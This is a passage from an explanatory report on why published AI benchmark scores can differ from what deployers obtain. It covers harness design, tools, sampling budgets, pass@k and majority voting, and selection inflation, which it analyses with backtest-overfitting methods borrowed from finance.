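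Opus 5's 30.2% may be mostly due to the harness. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% when run in it. TNW says that Opus 5 also completed every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents was testing its own product, and outside teams don't normally have access to the Semi-Private games, so its score and ARC Prize's may cover different games. Even so, a customer of Anthropic shouldn't read 30.2% as the limit of what Opus 5 can do.

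### Dividing a loss between harness and effort

The stepwise sum in the previous section assigns points to each change between the evaluator's configuration and the deployer's. ARC Prize's table shows how much those points can depend on the order of the changes.

Suppose the reported score is Astra's 98.6%, from the adapter at maximum effort, and a deployer uses the Standard harness with no reasoning effort, where Astra scores 35.2%. How much of the 63.4-point loss is attributed to the harness depends on which change is made first. If the harness changes first, the score falls to 62.7%, so the harness accounts for 35.9 points and effort for the other 27.5. If effort changes first, the score falls to 96.7%, so effort accounts for 1.9 points and the harness for 61.5.

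| Cause | Harness changed first | Effort changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 35.9 | 61.5 | 48.7 |
| Effort setting | 27.5 | 1.9 | 14.7 |
| Total | 63.4 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

Both calculations are correct, but they differ because each change lowers the score more when the other is also made. Astra can do without much new reasoning if it retains its earlier reasoning, and it can partly make up for lost memory by reasoning more at each step. Made separately, the changes lower the score by 35.9 and 1.9 points, which add up to 37.8. Made together, they lower it by 63.4 points, 25.6 more than that sum.

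The last column uses the Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. With two causes, this splits the 25.6 points equally, 12.8 to each. The shares always add up to the total loss and don't depend on which change is listed first.

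The method requires a score for every combination of the old and new settings, so n changes require 2ⁿ scores. Two changes require four, all of which ARC Prize published. Changing the model version, harness and sampling budget together would require eight, and the hypothetical firm with the coding model would need the developer's help to get them all.

The averages also depend on the end points. If the deployer used low effort instead of none, the total loss would be 81.1 points, with 58.2 from the harness and 22.9 from effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than at none, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in visible notes, which that harness keeps. The difference could also be chance variation between single runs.

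Starting from 35.2%, the adapter alone would add 61.5 points and maximum effort alone would add 27.5. Once the adapter is in place, maximum effort adds only 1.9. A deployer deciding what to fix needs these gains rather than the averages, which are more useful for describing where a loss came from.

### Tools and errors

ARC Prize's two harnesses differ mainly in memory. Neither provides tools beyond the moves of the game. According to ARC Prize's developer instructions, a model makes a move by naming an action in plain text or in a short structured format. Most harnesses used at work do provide tools, which can change a score as much as memory can.

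ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with the results of its human testers, who had no such tools.

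As mentioned earlier, o4-mini lost almost half of its score on MatSciBench, a set of materials-science problems, when it had to work without tools. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* argues that engineering benchmarks are especially sensitive to the loss of tools because they combine calculations that call for tools with images as well as text. A deployer whose security rules forbid an AI model to run code could see a similar loss on such problems.

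Adding tools can make results worse. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind The Duck, found this with hand-crafted tools. Tools also cost money even when the model doesn't use them, because the harness has to include a description of each one in every request.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) measured that cost on a single job in an online code repository. The agent had to find an open issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a request to merge it, and count the files in a folder. The researchers tried seven harnesses and five models, though not every combination, and checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. Two harnesses that offered little more than a command line completed every run. They cost between 5 and 28 times less than the other five,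 even when those five had no extra tools connected.

One small model, run on the researchers' own hardware, completed the job in every harness, but the cost varied by a factor of 139. A benchmark that reported only completion would have given every harness the same score. The exact ratios may not hold elsewhere, since this was one job and most configurations ran only once. The researchers also charged full price for text that the harness sent repeatedly, which many providers discount. Still, the difference is large enough to remain substantial after sizable corrections.

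The harness also determines what happens when a tool fails. It can show the model the error message, retry the call, or stop the run. Some failures are hard to notice. In one of Alier Forment and colleagues' setups, a mistake in a configuration file made the tool server send the name of a password instead of the password, and the repository refused every request. The agent did what it could and reported a partial result. The cost looked ordinary and the logs recorded no error, so an outside observer would have concluded that the tools weren't good enough for the job. The researchers found the cause only because the agent's closing message mentioned the password's name. After they fixed the mistake, the agent completed the job in all three attempts.

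A deployer could easily make the same mistake and blame the model for the shortfall. It would also pay more for the failed runs, since the median failed run in the study used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median successful one.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test, and the difference between its two harnesses matters a great deal in long games. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared harnesses on more ordinary work. GAIA's questions for general assistants require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question, and published the hypotheses before collecting the data.

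The first harness, ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and acting in one loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays three roles: it plans the work, carries it out and reviews the progress. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. For each model, the table gives the difference between the best and the worst harness:

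| Model | Gap at Level 1 (points) | Gap at Level 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, between Opus 4.7's 56% with ReAct and its 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. These figures exclude runs that hit a fault in the exchange of data with Anthropic's servers, which mostly affected the second and third harnesses. When Starace counts those runs as failures, this gap falls to 14 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 22). The 28-point figure is a better estimate of the harness's effect when everything works, but the 14-point figure may be closer to what a customer would have obtained at the time, because customers can't exclude runs that crash.

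Starace also points out that ReAct had different tools from the other two harnesses. It had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. The 28 points therefore include the effect of the tools. The other two harnesses had identical tools and worked about equally well for Opus, raising the odds of a correct answer over ReAct by factors of about 3.3 and 3.6 in Starace's statistical model. But the structure clearly mattered for Haiku, which got only 22.6% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, well below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater.

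Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one harness is better than another. Each score is a noisy average, so the best and worst of three would differ even if the harnesses were equally good. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may be mostly noise. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to save money, and a deployer that leaves them on could see different gaps.

Tool errors may explain part of the difference. On the harder questions, attempts in which a tool failed still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. Starace suggests that a reviewer can catch a failed step, or that a written plan survives it, but didn't test either idea.

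As with Astra, the better result didn't cost more. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on the harder questions, at 86%. It was also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater.

Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on their harness held for the Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest of them, had the largest gap. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of task. They asked stronger models to write harnesses for weaker ones, using four benchmarks about what people believe and want. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91% on questions that the stronger model hadn't seen. GPT-5.4-mini gained more than the more capable Gemini 3.5 Flash did, the reverse of the Opus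 result.

The two studies are compatible because their harnesses did different things. Most of Qian and colleagues' gains came from moving the reasoning out of the model and into ordinary code, and one of the benchmarks was so regular that fixed rules could answer much of it. This kind of harness helps most when the model reasons badly. Starace's harnesses left the reasoning to the model and organised its work, which may help only a model that can carry out a plan.

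A deployer could use Qian and colleagues' method to beat a published score by a wide margin, but only under similar conditions. The stronger models had 195 questions with correct answers to practise on, drawn from the same benchmarks as the final test. A firm that processes many similar invoices could collect such a sample. If a firm's tasks are all different, its harness could fail on new ones, as happened with Opus 4.6's hand-crafted harness, which was nearly perfect on a known game but useless on a new one.

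### Backtesting engines

Investors have a similar problem with engines, the software that runs their backtests. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five engines, four widely used open-source packages and one they wrote themselves. They used the prices of 180 large American companies from 2020 to 2024, split into 30 groups of six, and gave every engine the same instructions.

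All five engines gave identical results for the one strategy run without trading costs. With costs, their total returns differed by at most 0.18% for simple strategies, such as buying equal amounts and holding them, and by up to 3.71% for a strategy that replaced the whole portfolio every month. The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate by the variability of that return. Its sign, which shows whether the strategy beat cash, was the same in all five engines for every strategy.

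Some of the engines had silent faults, like the bad password in Alier Forment and colleagues' study. By default, one package divided the user's commission rate by 100. Another stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without warning, and Yin and colleagues excluded it from the comparison. In both cases, the user would have received a plausible return.

In both fields, differences tend to build up over long runs. Engines diverged most when a strategy traded heavily, because each trade added a small difference in calculated costs. Opus 4.7's gap between harnesses grew from 3 points on GAIA's easier questions to 28 on the harder ones, and the gaps were larger still on ARC-AGI-3's long games. Haiku's gap, however, was about the same on GAIA's easier and harder questions.

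The differences between engines are much smaller because an engine only calculates the result of trades that the strategy's rules have already fixed. The user also specifies the costs, so an engine that charges a hundredth of the commission is wrong. A harness affects the decisions themselves, because the model chooses its next action based on what the harness shows it. ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded Astra's reasoning and the adapter kept it, and both worked as their designers intended. Yin and colleagues could trace every difference to trading costs because the engines' results were identical without them. AI evaluators have no equivalent baseline, because they can't run an agent without deciding what information it receives.

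## Sampling budgets and repeated attempts

Two teams can run the same model in the same harness and still get different scores if one uses more compute on each task. There are four common ways to do this, and a deployer needs different things to copy each one.

The simplest way for a deployer to use more compute on a task is to choose a higher effort setting, which requires only money and time. Majority voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is poorly suited to bug fixes, because two good fixes for the same bug rarely match line for line. A deployer with a verifier can instead generate several answers and use the verifier to choose one. The deployer can also let the model submit an answer, find out whether it was right, and try again. This requires a verifier fast enough to use in the middle of a job and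 a harness that passes the result back to the model.

### Two sets of tasks with the same score

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all-k success = pᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Evaluators don't know p, so they run the task n times and count the c correct results. Putting c/n in place of p gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced an estimator that removes this bias:

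pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k results with no correct result. With 3 correct results out of 10 and k = 5, the fraction is 21/252 and the estimate is 91.7%. Using p = 0.3 in the simple formula would give 83.2%. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the matching estimator for all-k success, C(c, k) / C(n, k). They wanted a measure for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

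A model could have a pass@1 of 30% on two different sets of tasks. In the even set, every task has p = 0.3. In the split set, half the tasks have p = 0.6 and the model can't solve any of the other half.

| Measure | Even set | Split set |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@8 | 94.2% | 50.0% |
| All-8 success | 0.007% | 0.84% |

With eight attempts per task, a model solves almost every task in the even set but no more than half of those in the split set. Its consistency is more than 100 times higher on the split set, although neither result would be much use to a deployer. Working out any of these figures requires the number of successes on each task, which developers seldom publish, and not just the 30% score.

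In real benchmarks, a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. In Yao and colleagues' test of a simulated shop assistant, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks when given one try, but it succeeded on all eight tries for only about 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, that second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed most of the time on others.

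### Choosing with a verifier

Deployers can obtain a reported pass@k only if they can recognise a right answer when the model produces one. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early coding model, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. When they drew 100 samples per problem and kept one that passed the problem's tests, it solved 77.5%. When they instead kept the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%, a gain of 6.8 points rather than 39.8.

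Those tests also did the final grading, so any fix that passed them counted as correct. A firm's own tests are less complete. Suppose they pass every correct fix but also have an independent 10% chance of passing each wrong one, and the firm takes the first fix that passes in up to eight attempts. Its success rate would then be 79% on the even set instead of 94%, and 47% on the split set instead of 50%. The firm would also accept a wrong fix for 57% of the bugs that the model can't solve.

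Repeated attempts are more useful when a correct answer can be checked automatically. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so anyone who has stated the theorem correctly can keep trying until a proof passes. Market analyses have no similar checker. If one of eight analyses is right but the reader can't tell which, the seven extra attempts don't help, and pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is the better guide to what the reader will get.

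The best settings can also depend on the number of samples. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100. More randomness produces more varied attempts, which helps when a verifier chooses among them. A deployer that copies the settings behind a pass@100 score but uses only the first answer could do worse than the model's best pass@1.

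### When majority voting helps

Voting needs no verifier, but it can make results worse. Liu (2026) explains in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that, on a question with two possible answers, more votes push the result towards the right answer if p is above 50% and towards the wrong one if p is below 50%. If all the tasks in the example were questions of this kind, a vote among nine answers would score 9.9% on the even set and 36.7% on the split set. Voting would sharply lower the even set's score, although that set gains far more from a verifier than the split set does.

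With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are all different. But a long list of options doesn't guarantee a gain. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) reports that 20 voters beat the best single model by only 1.8 points on 1,500 medical cases with over 100 possible diseases. It attributes the small gain to votes scattered across too many diseases, but voters that shared the same mistakes would produce the same result.

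Voting among repeated answers can raise a model's average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected 64 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond from two small open models. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3% but made a correct answer less likely on 65.7%. The averages rose because the gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the majority. Accuracy on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can fall by only 10 points, whereas the largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

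Agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether the most common answer was right. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Stronger models should have fewer questions on which a wrong answer is the most common, but voting would still entrench their errors on those questions.

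*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar split in a model that checked coding agents' work against a list of requirements. For about 80% of the requirements, most of the model's nine verdicts were right, and voting brought accuracy close to 100%. For the other 20%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 0% with nine. The 0% is guaranteed, because this group was defined as the requirements that most of the nine verdicts got wrong. The group's size is the useful finding, because more votes won't correct the result for most of these requirements.

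If a model gives the same answer every time, voting across repeated runs adds cost without changing the result. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual people would vote and made the same prediction in all five runs for over 99% of them.

A deployer can check cheaply whether voting is likely to help with yes-or-no decisions. Liu shows that two answers to each question in a sample with known answers are enough to set limits on the gain. Suppose a firm tries this with 200 questions:

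| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 120 | 140 |
| One right, one wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy with one answer | 75% | 75% |
| Possible accuracy with three votes | 78% to 84% | 72% to 79% |

Three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. Ignoring sampling error, voting must therefore help Model X, but it could harm Model Y.

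Voting and verification also work together. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), a strong verifier's answer replaced one of seven votes on maths problems. Accuracy rose by 15 points in the 158 of 570 rounds of voting where the leading answer was at most two votes ahead. The verifier added nothing when the lead was three or more, because changing one vote can't change the winner. A deployer using this method could therefore pay for the verifier only when the lead is two votes or fewer and get the same accuracy.

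### Repeated attempts in published scores

Developers once advertised scores obtained by majority vote. In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Google sampled 32 answers to each question and used the majority answer when enough of them agreed. The model scored 83.7% with the usual single answer and five worked examples. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one sample, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a scoring model chose from 1,000.

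GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench, mentioned earlier, is a current example. OpenAI also published the lower single-attempt score, so a deployer that can't check its results at least knows which figure to use.

Many published scores involve repeated runs that give the model no extra chances. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists one to five runs for each test in its current index, and Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times. In both cases the evaluators average the runs, which makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise but doesn't raise it. Readers often can't tell whether repeated runs were averaged or gave the model extra chances. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues went through for their benchmarks, 56% did not state the number of independent runs per task and 69% gave no token budget.

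### What larger budgets bought

The same study, from June 2026, tested every method described here except majority voting. It used six Claude and GPT models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all in the same simple harness with compaction. Each model ran each task ten times, five with feedback on correctness and five without.

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0 (86 tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 programming tasks), FrontierMath (12 problems), the hard part of HealthBench (100 medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions). The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from the last of these, because a model with unlimited attempts could guess its way to the answer. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the models:

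| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmission | One long run | Ten short runs, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
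| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |

HealthBench gives partial credit, so for everything after the budget gain, the researchers counted a conversation as solved if it scored above the median.

Larger budgets helped most in mathematics and expert knowledge, although the gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. They helped little in programming, where evaluators already allow long runs, or in medicine, where the models stopped improving early. McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from two cybersecurity tests. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving near the 100-million-token limit.

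Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded. Deployers can seldom provide such feedback on hard expert questions, because the people asking them seldom have an answer key.

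Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A real user would probably take the first or the last. When the researchers scored the runs that way, results fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall. In a small pilot, using a model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

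The last two columns compare ten short runs with one long run using the same total number of tokens. Ten short runs did better on average, but newer models gained less from them. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If later models continue this trend, deployers without a verifier will lose less, because with one long run they won't have to choose among ten results.

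McFadyen and colleagues warn that their results are a lower bound on what extra computing can achieve, because they used one general harness and no elaborate search methods. That warning is right for a risk assessor, but many of the same figures overstate what a buyer can obtain without knowing which submission is correct.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model left to work unattended has to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models for this with questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers measured whether each model answered consistently across both repeated tries and variants.

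Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They solved 100% of the families when one success within four tries was enough. When the researchers required consistency, the average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest.

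Weaker models look almost as good as stronger ones if they get several tries. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared, scores with four tries ranged from 98.5% to 100%, but consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who relied on the four-try scores might choose the cheapest model and find that it fails unpredictably on most kinds of task.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy work in general, because the researchers looked for questions that cause trouble. They built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of the five, so its 92.4% isn't a direct result of this selection, but the questions still concentrate on known weaknesses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A higher effort setting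 may therefore not close the gap for a firm that processes scanned forms.

### Price and waiting time

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results for a range of budgets instead of just one, so that deployers can see where further spending stops being worthwhile. However, 93% of the sources they checked disclosed no cost limit.

The two sets of tasks from earlier show why a deployer needs the whole range. Suppose an attempt costs $1, tests check each result for free, and the firm stops at the first success or after eight attempts. The firm then spends an average of $3.33 per solved task in the even set and $9.67 in the split set, where most of the money goes to tasks that the model can't solve.

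The cost of each additional success differs even more. In the even set, it stays at $3.33 no matter how many attempts have failed. In the split set, the tasks that remain after several failures are mostly hopeless, so an additional success costs about $28 on the fourth attempt and $67 on the fifth. If a solved task is worth $40, as in the earlier example, the firm should stop after four attempts in the split set but keep trying in the even set.

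Running the attempts at the same time is faster but costs more. If each takes ten minutes, eight simultaneous attempts finish in about ten minutes and cost $8. Running them one after another in the even set costs an average of $3.14 per task, but takes 31 minutes on average and 80 at worst. A programmer who leaves the work running overnight can use the cheaper option, but even ten minutes is too long for a customer on the phone.

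These costs rise sharply if a person has to check the fixes. If each failed fix takes $30 of an engineer's time, a success in the even set costs $73.33, because more than two failures precede it on average. The firm would then lose money on a $40 bug from the first attempt, even though the model's pass@8 is 94%.

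## Choosing the best of many configurations

Besides giving a model several attempts at each task, a developer can run a whole benchmark under several configurations and publish the highest score. Part of that score's lead may be real, because some prompts and harnesses work better than others. The rest is due to luck and is called selection inflation.

Investors call their version of this problem backtest overfitting, because the trading rule a researcher chooses may fit only chance patterns in past prices. An overfitted rule does well on the data used to choose it (in-sample) but worse on data that played no part in the choice (out-of-sample).

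### The best of several worthless strategies

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N worthless strategies should look. They judge a strategy by its annual Sharpe ratio, the measure of return relative to variability introduced earlier. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the results of the N strategies are independent, the best measured ratio averages about

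E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Z⁻¹[p] is the value that a standard normal variable (average 0, standard deviation 1) stays below with probability p. For ten strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted average is 1.57. A researcher who tries ten worthless strategies on one year of prices should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. The formula is an approximation for large N, but it is close even for ten strategies, where the exact figure is 1.54. A trading rule with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and the expected best Sharpe ratio among them is above 2.6 if all are worthless.

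More data reduce the problem. With y years of prices, the expected best ratio shrinks by a factor of √y. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum backtest length. If S is the Sharpe ratio that a researcher doesn't want to reach by luck alone, the backtest needs at least

(E[max] / S)² years, which is always less than 2 ln N / S².

With S = 1, ten trials require about two and a half years of data and 45 trials require five. A researcher with five years of prices should therefore try no more than about 45 independent strategies. Similar strategies count as fewer trials, so a researcher who tries small variations on one idea can test more than that. A backtest that meets the length requirement can still be overfitted, because the rule only keeps the best result due to luck below S on average.

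The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects a result for the search that produced it. It requires the number of trials and the variance V of their Sharpe ratios. Gençay (2026) explains in *Can a search hold its own bar?* that multiplying √V by the expected maximum for that number of trials gives the best ratio that luck alone should produce. The deflated Sharpe ratio expresses how far the best result exceeds this threshold as a confidence level, adjusted for returns that don't follow a normal distribution.

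Suppose a researcher tries 45 strategies on five years of prices. The strategies' measured ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the highest is 1.3. The bar is 0.45 × 2.24, or about 1.0. The best strategy exceeds it by two-thirds of a standard error, which gives a confidence level of about 75%. If the researcher had tried only that strategy, the bar would have been zero and the confidence level would have been 99.8%.

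### Held-out data and hidden trials

One remedy is to choose a strategy on one part of the data and test it on the rest. If the researcher tests only once, on data that had no influence on the choice, the result is unbiased no matter how many strategies they tried before. But outsiders can't tell whether the researcher tested only once. If the chosen strategy fails, the researcher can choose another, test it on the same held-out data, and publish only the one that passes. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing, 20 independent tries give a 64% chance that at least one will.

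In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) compare this to a company that varies the colour, taste and shape of a useless headache pill. If the company tests each version separately at the 5% level, about one in 20 will appear to work. Their 2014 paper describes a fraud based on the same principle. An adviser sends a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and the other half that they will fall. Each month, the adviser repeats this with only those who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts, and they don't know about the other 10,230 recipients.

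Hold-out has other weaknesses. A researcher usually remembers how markets moved during the held-out years and can unintentionally design a strategy around that knowledge. Holding out data also makes small samples smaller. Half of a 198-question benchmark is 99 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points for a model with 75% accuracy. Leinweber, cited earlier on trading costs, and a colleague avoided both problems by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to report six months later how it had performed on the new prices. AI evaluators can do something similar with tasks written after the developer has fixed the configuration.

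### The probability of backtest overfitting

A researcher who keeps the results of every trial can estimate how reliable the choice was. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define this probability as the chance that the best strategy in-sample ranks below the median of all the strategies out-of-sample. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Make a table with a column for each strategy and a row for each day's profit or loss.
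2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy that performed best in them.
4. Rank that strategy against all the others in the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible choice of half the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870.
6. Calculate the share of these choices in which the winner ranked below the median.

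Bailey and colleagues also convert each of the winner's ranks r, from 1 for the worst strategy to N for the best, into ω = r/(N + 1), and then into ln[ω/(1 − ω)]. The result is negative when the winner ranks below the median. The less these values vary, the more consistent the winner's rank is.

The method needs only a table of results, so it can be carried over to AI by replacing days with tasks. The following example is invented for the purpose. A developer tries four configurations on 200 bugs, in four blocks of 50, and counts the bugs that each one fixes:

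| Configuration | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 33 | 40 | 34 | 149 |
| B | 35 | 39 | 36 | 37 | 147 |
| C | 34 | 40 | 32 | 39 | 145 |
| D | 37 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 143 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. Each half has 100 bugs, so the counts are also percentages:

| Blocks for choosing | Winner | Score there | Score in the other half | Rank in the other half |
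|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 75% | 74% | 1st |
| 3 and 4 | A | 74% | 75% | 1st |
| 1 and 3 | A | 82% | 67% | 4th |
| 2 and 4 | C | 79% | 66% | 4th |
| 1 and 4 | A | 76% | 73% | 2nd |
| 2 and 3 | B | 75% | 72% | 3rd |

The winner ranks below the median in three of the six cases, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 50%. On average, the winners score 76.8% on the bugs used to choose them and 71.2% on the rest, which is lower than the 73.0% average of all four configurations. Because the set of bugs is fixed, a configuration that scores above its overall score on one half must score below it on the other. If the developer publishes A's 74.5%, readers have little reason to think A is better than D.

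A real estimate would need more configurations and blocks than this. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks and many more than ten trials, and suggest rejecting a strategy if the probability exceeds 5%. Tasks have no time order, so a tester could assign them to blocks at random, but keeping bugs from the same program together would be sensible because they may share quirks.

The method can distinguish between two backtests that look similarly good. Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The method put the probability of overfitting at 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to another random series and repeated the search, the best ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the probability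 of overfitting fell to 13%.

The probability can be high even when the winner is good. If every strategy is skilful and about equally good, the winner's rank will be unstable. That may be common in AI, where several sensible prompts often work about equally well. The estimate is also accurate only if researchers report their trials honestly. Leaving out failed trials makes it too low, and so does adding configurations that are bound to fail, because the winner easily outranks them. Bailey and colleagues warn against choosing strategies by this measure, because researchers would then overfit the measure itself.

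### The same calculation for a benchmark

The formula for worthless strategies also applies to benchmark scores, although the calculations here are new. The GPQA Diamond science test has 198 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of one run is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or 3.1 percentage points. If a developer tries ten equally good configurations with independent errors, the best score will be too high by about 1.57 standard errors on average, or 4.8 points. The developer would then publish a score of about 80% for a configuration that is no better than the other nine.

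Configurations of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so their errors aren't independent. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.7, the excess is a little over 2.6 points.

The minimum backtest length also has a benchmark version. To keep the expected excess at or below ε, a benchmark needs about p(1 − p)(E[max]/ε)² questions, where p is the true accuracy. For 45 independent trials, an accuracy of 75% and a limit of two percentage points, that is about 2,340 questions, almost 12 times as many as GPQA Diamond has. Forty-five trials aren't many for a developer, since five prompts, three harnesses and three effort settings make 45 combinations.

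The standard error of 3.1 points has two sources. A model may answer the same question differently on another run, and another set of questions might suit it better or worse. Suppose a model always answers half of the 198 questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the others. Variation between runs then contributes a standard error of 2.5 points, and variation between sets of similar questions contributes 1.8 points. The squares of these errors add up, so the total standard error is 3.1 points. Averaging five runs cuts the first error to 1.1 points but leaves the second at 1.8.

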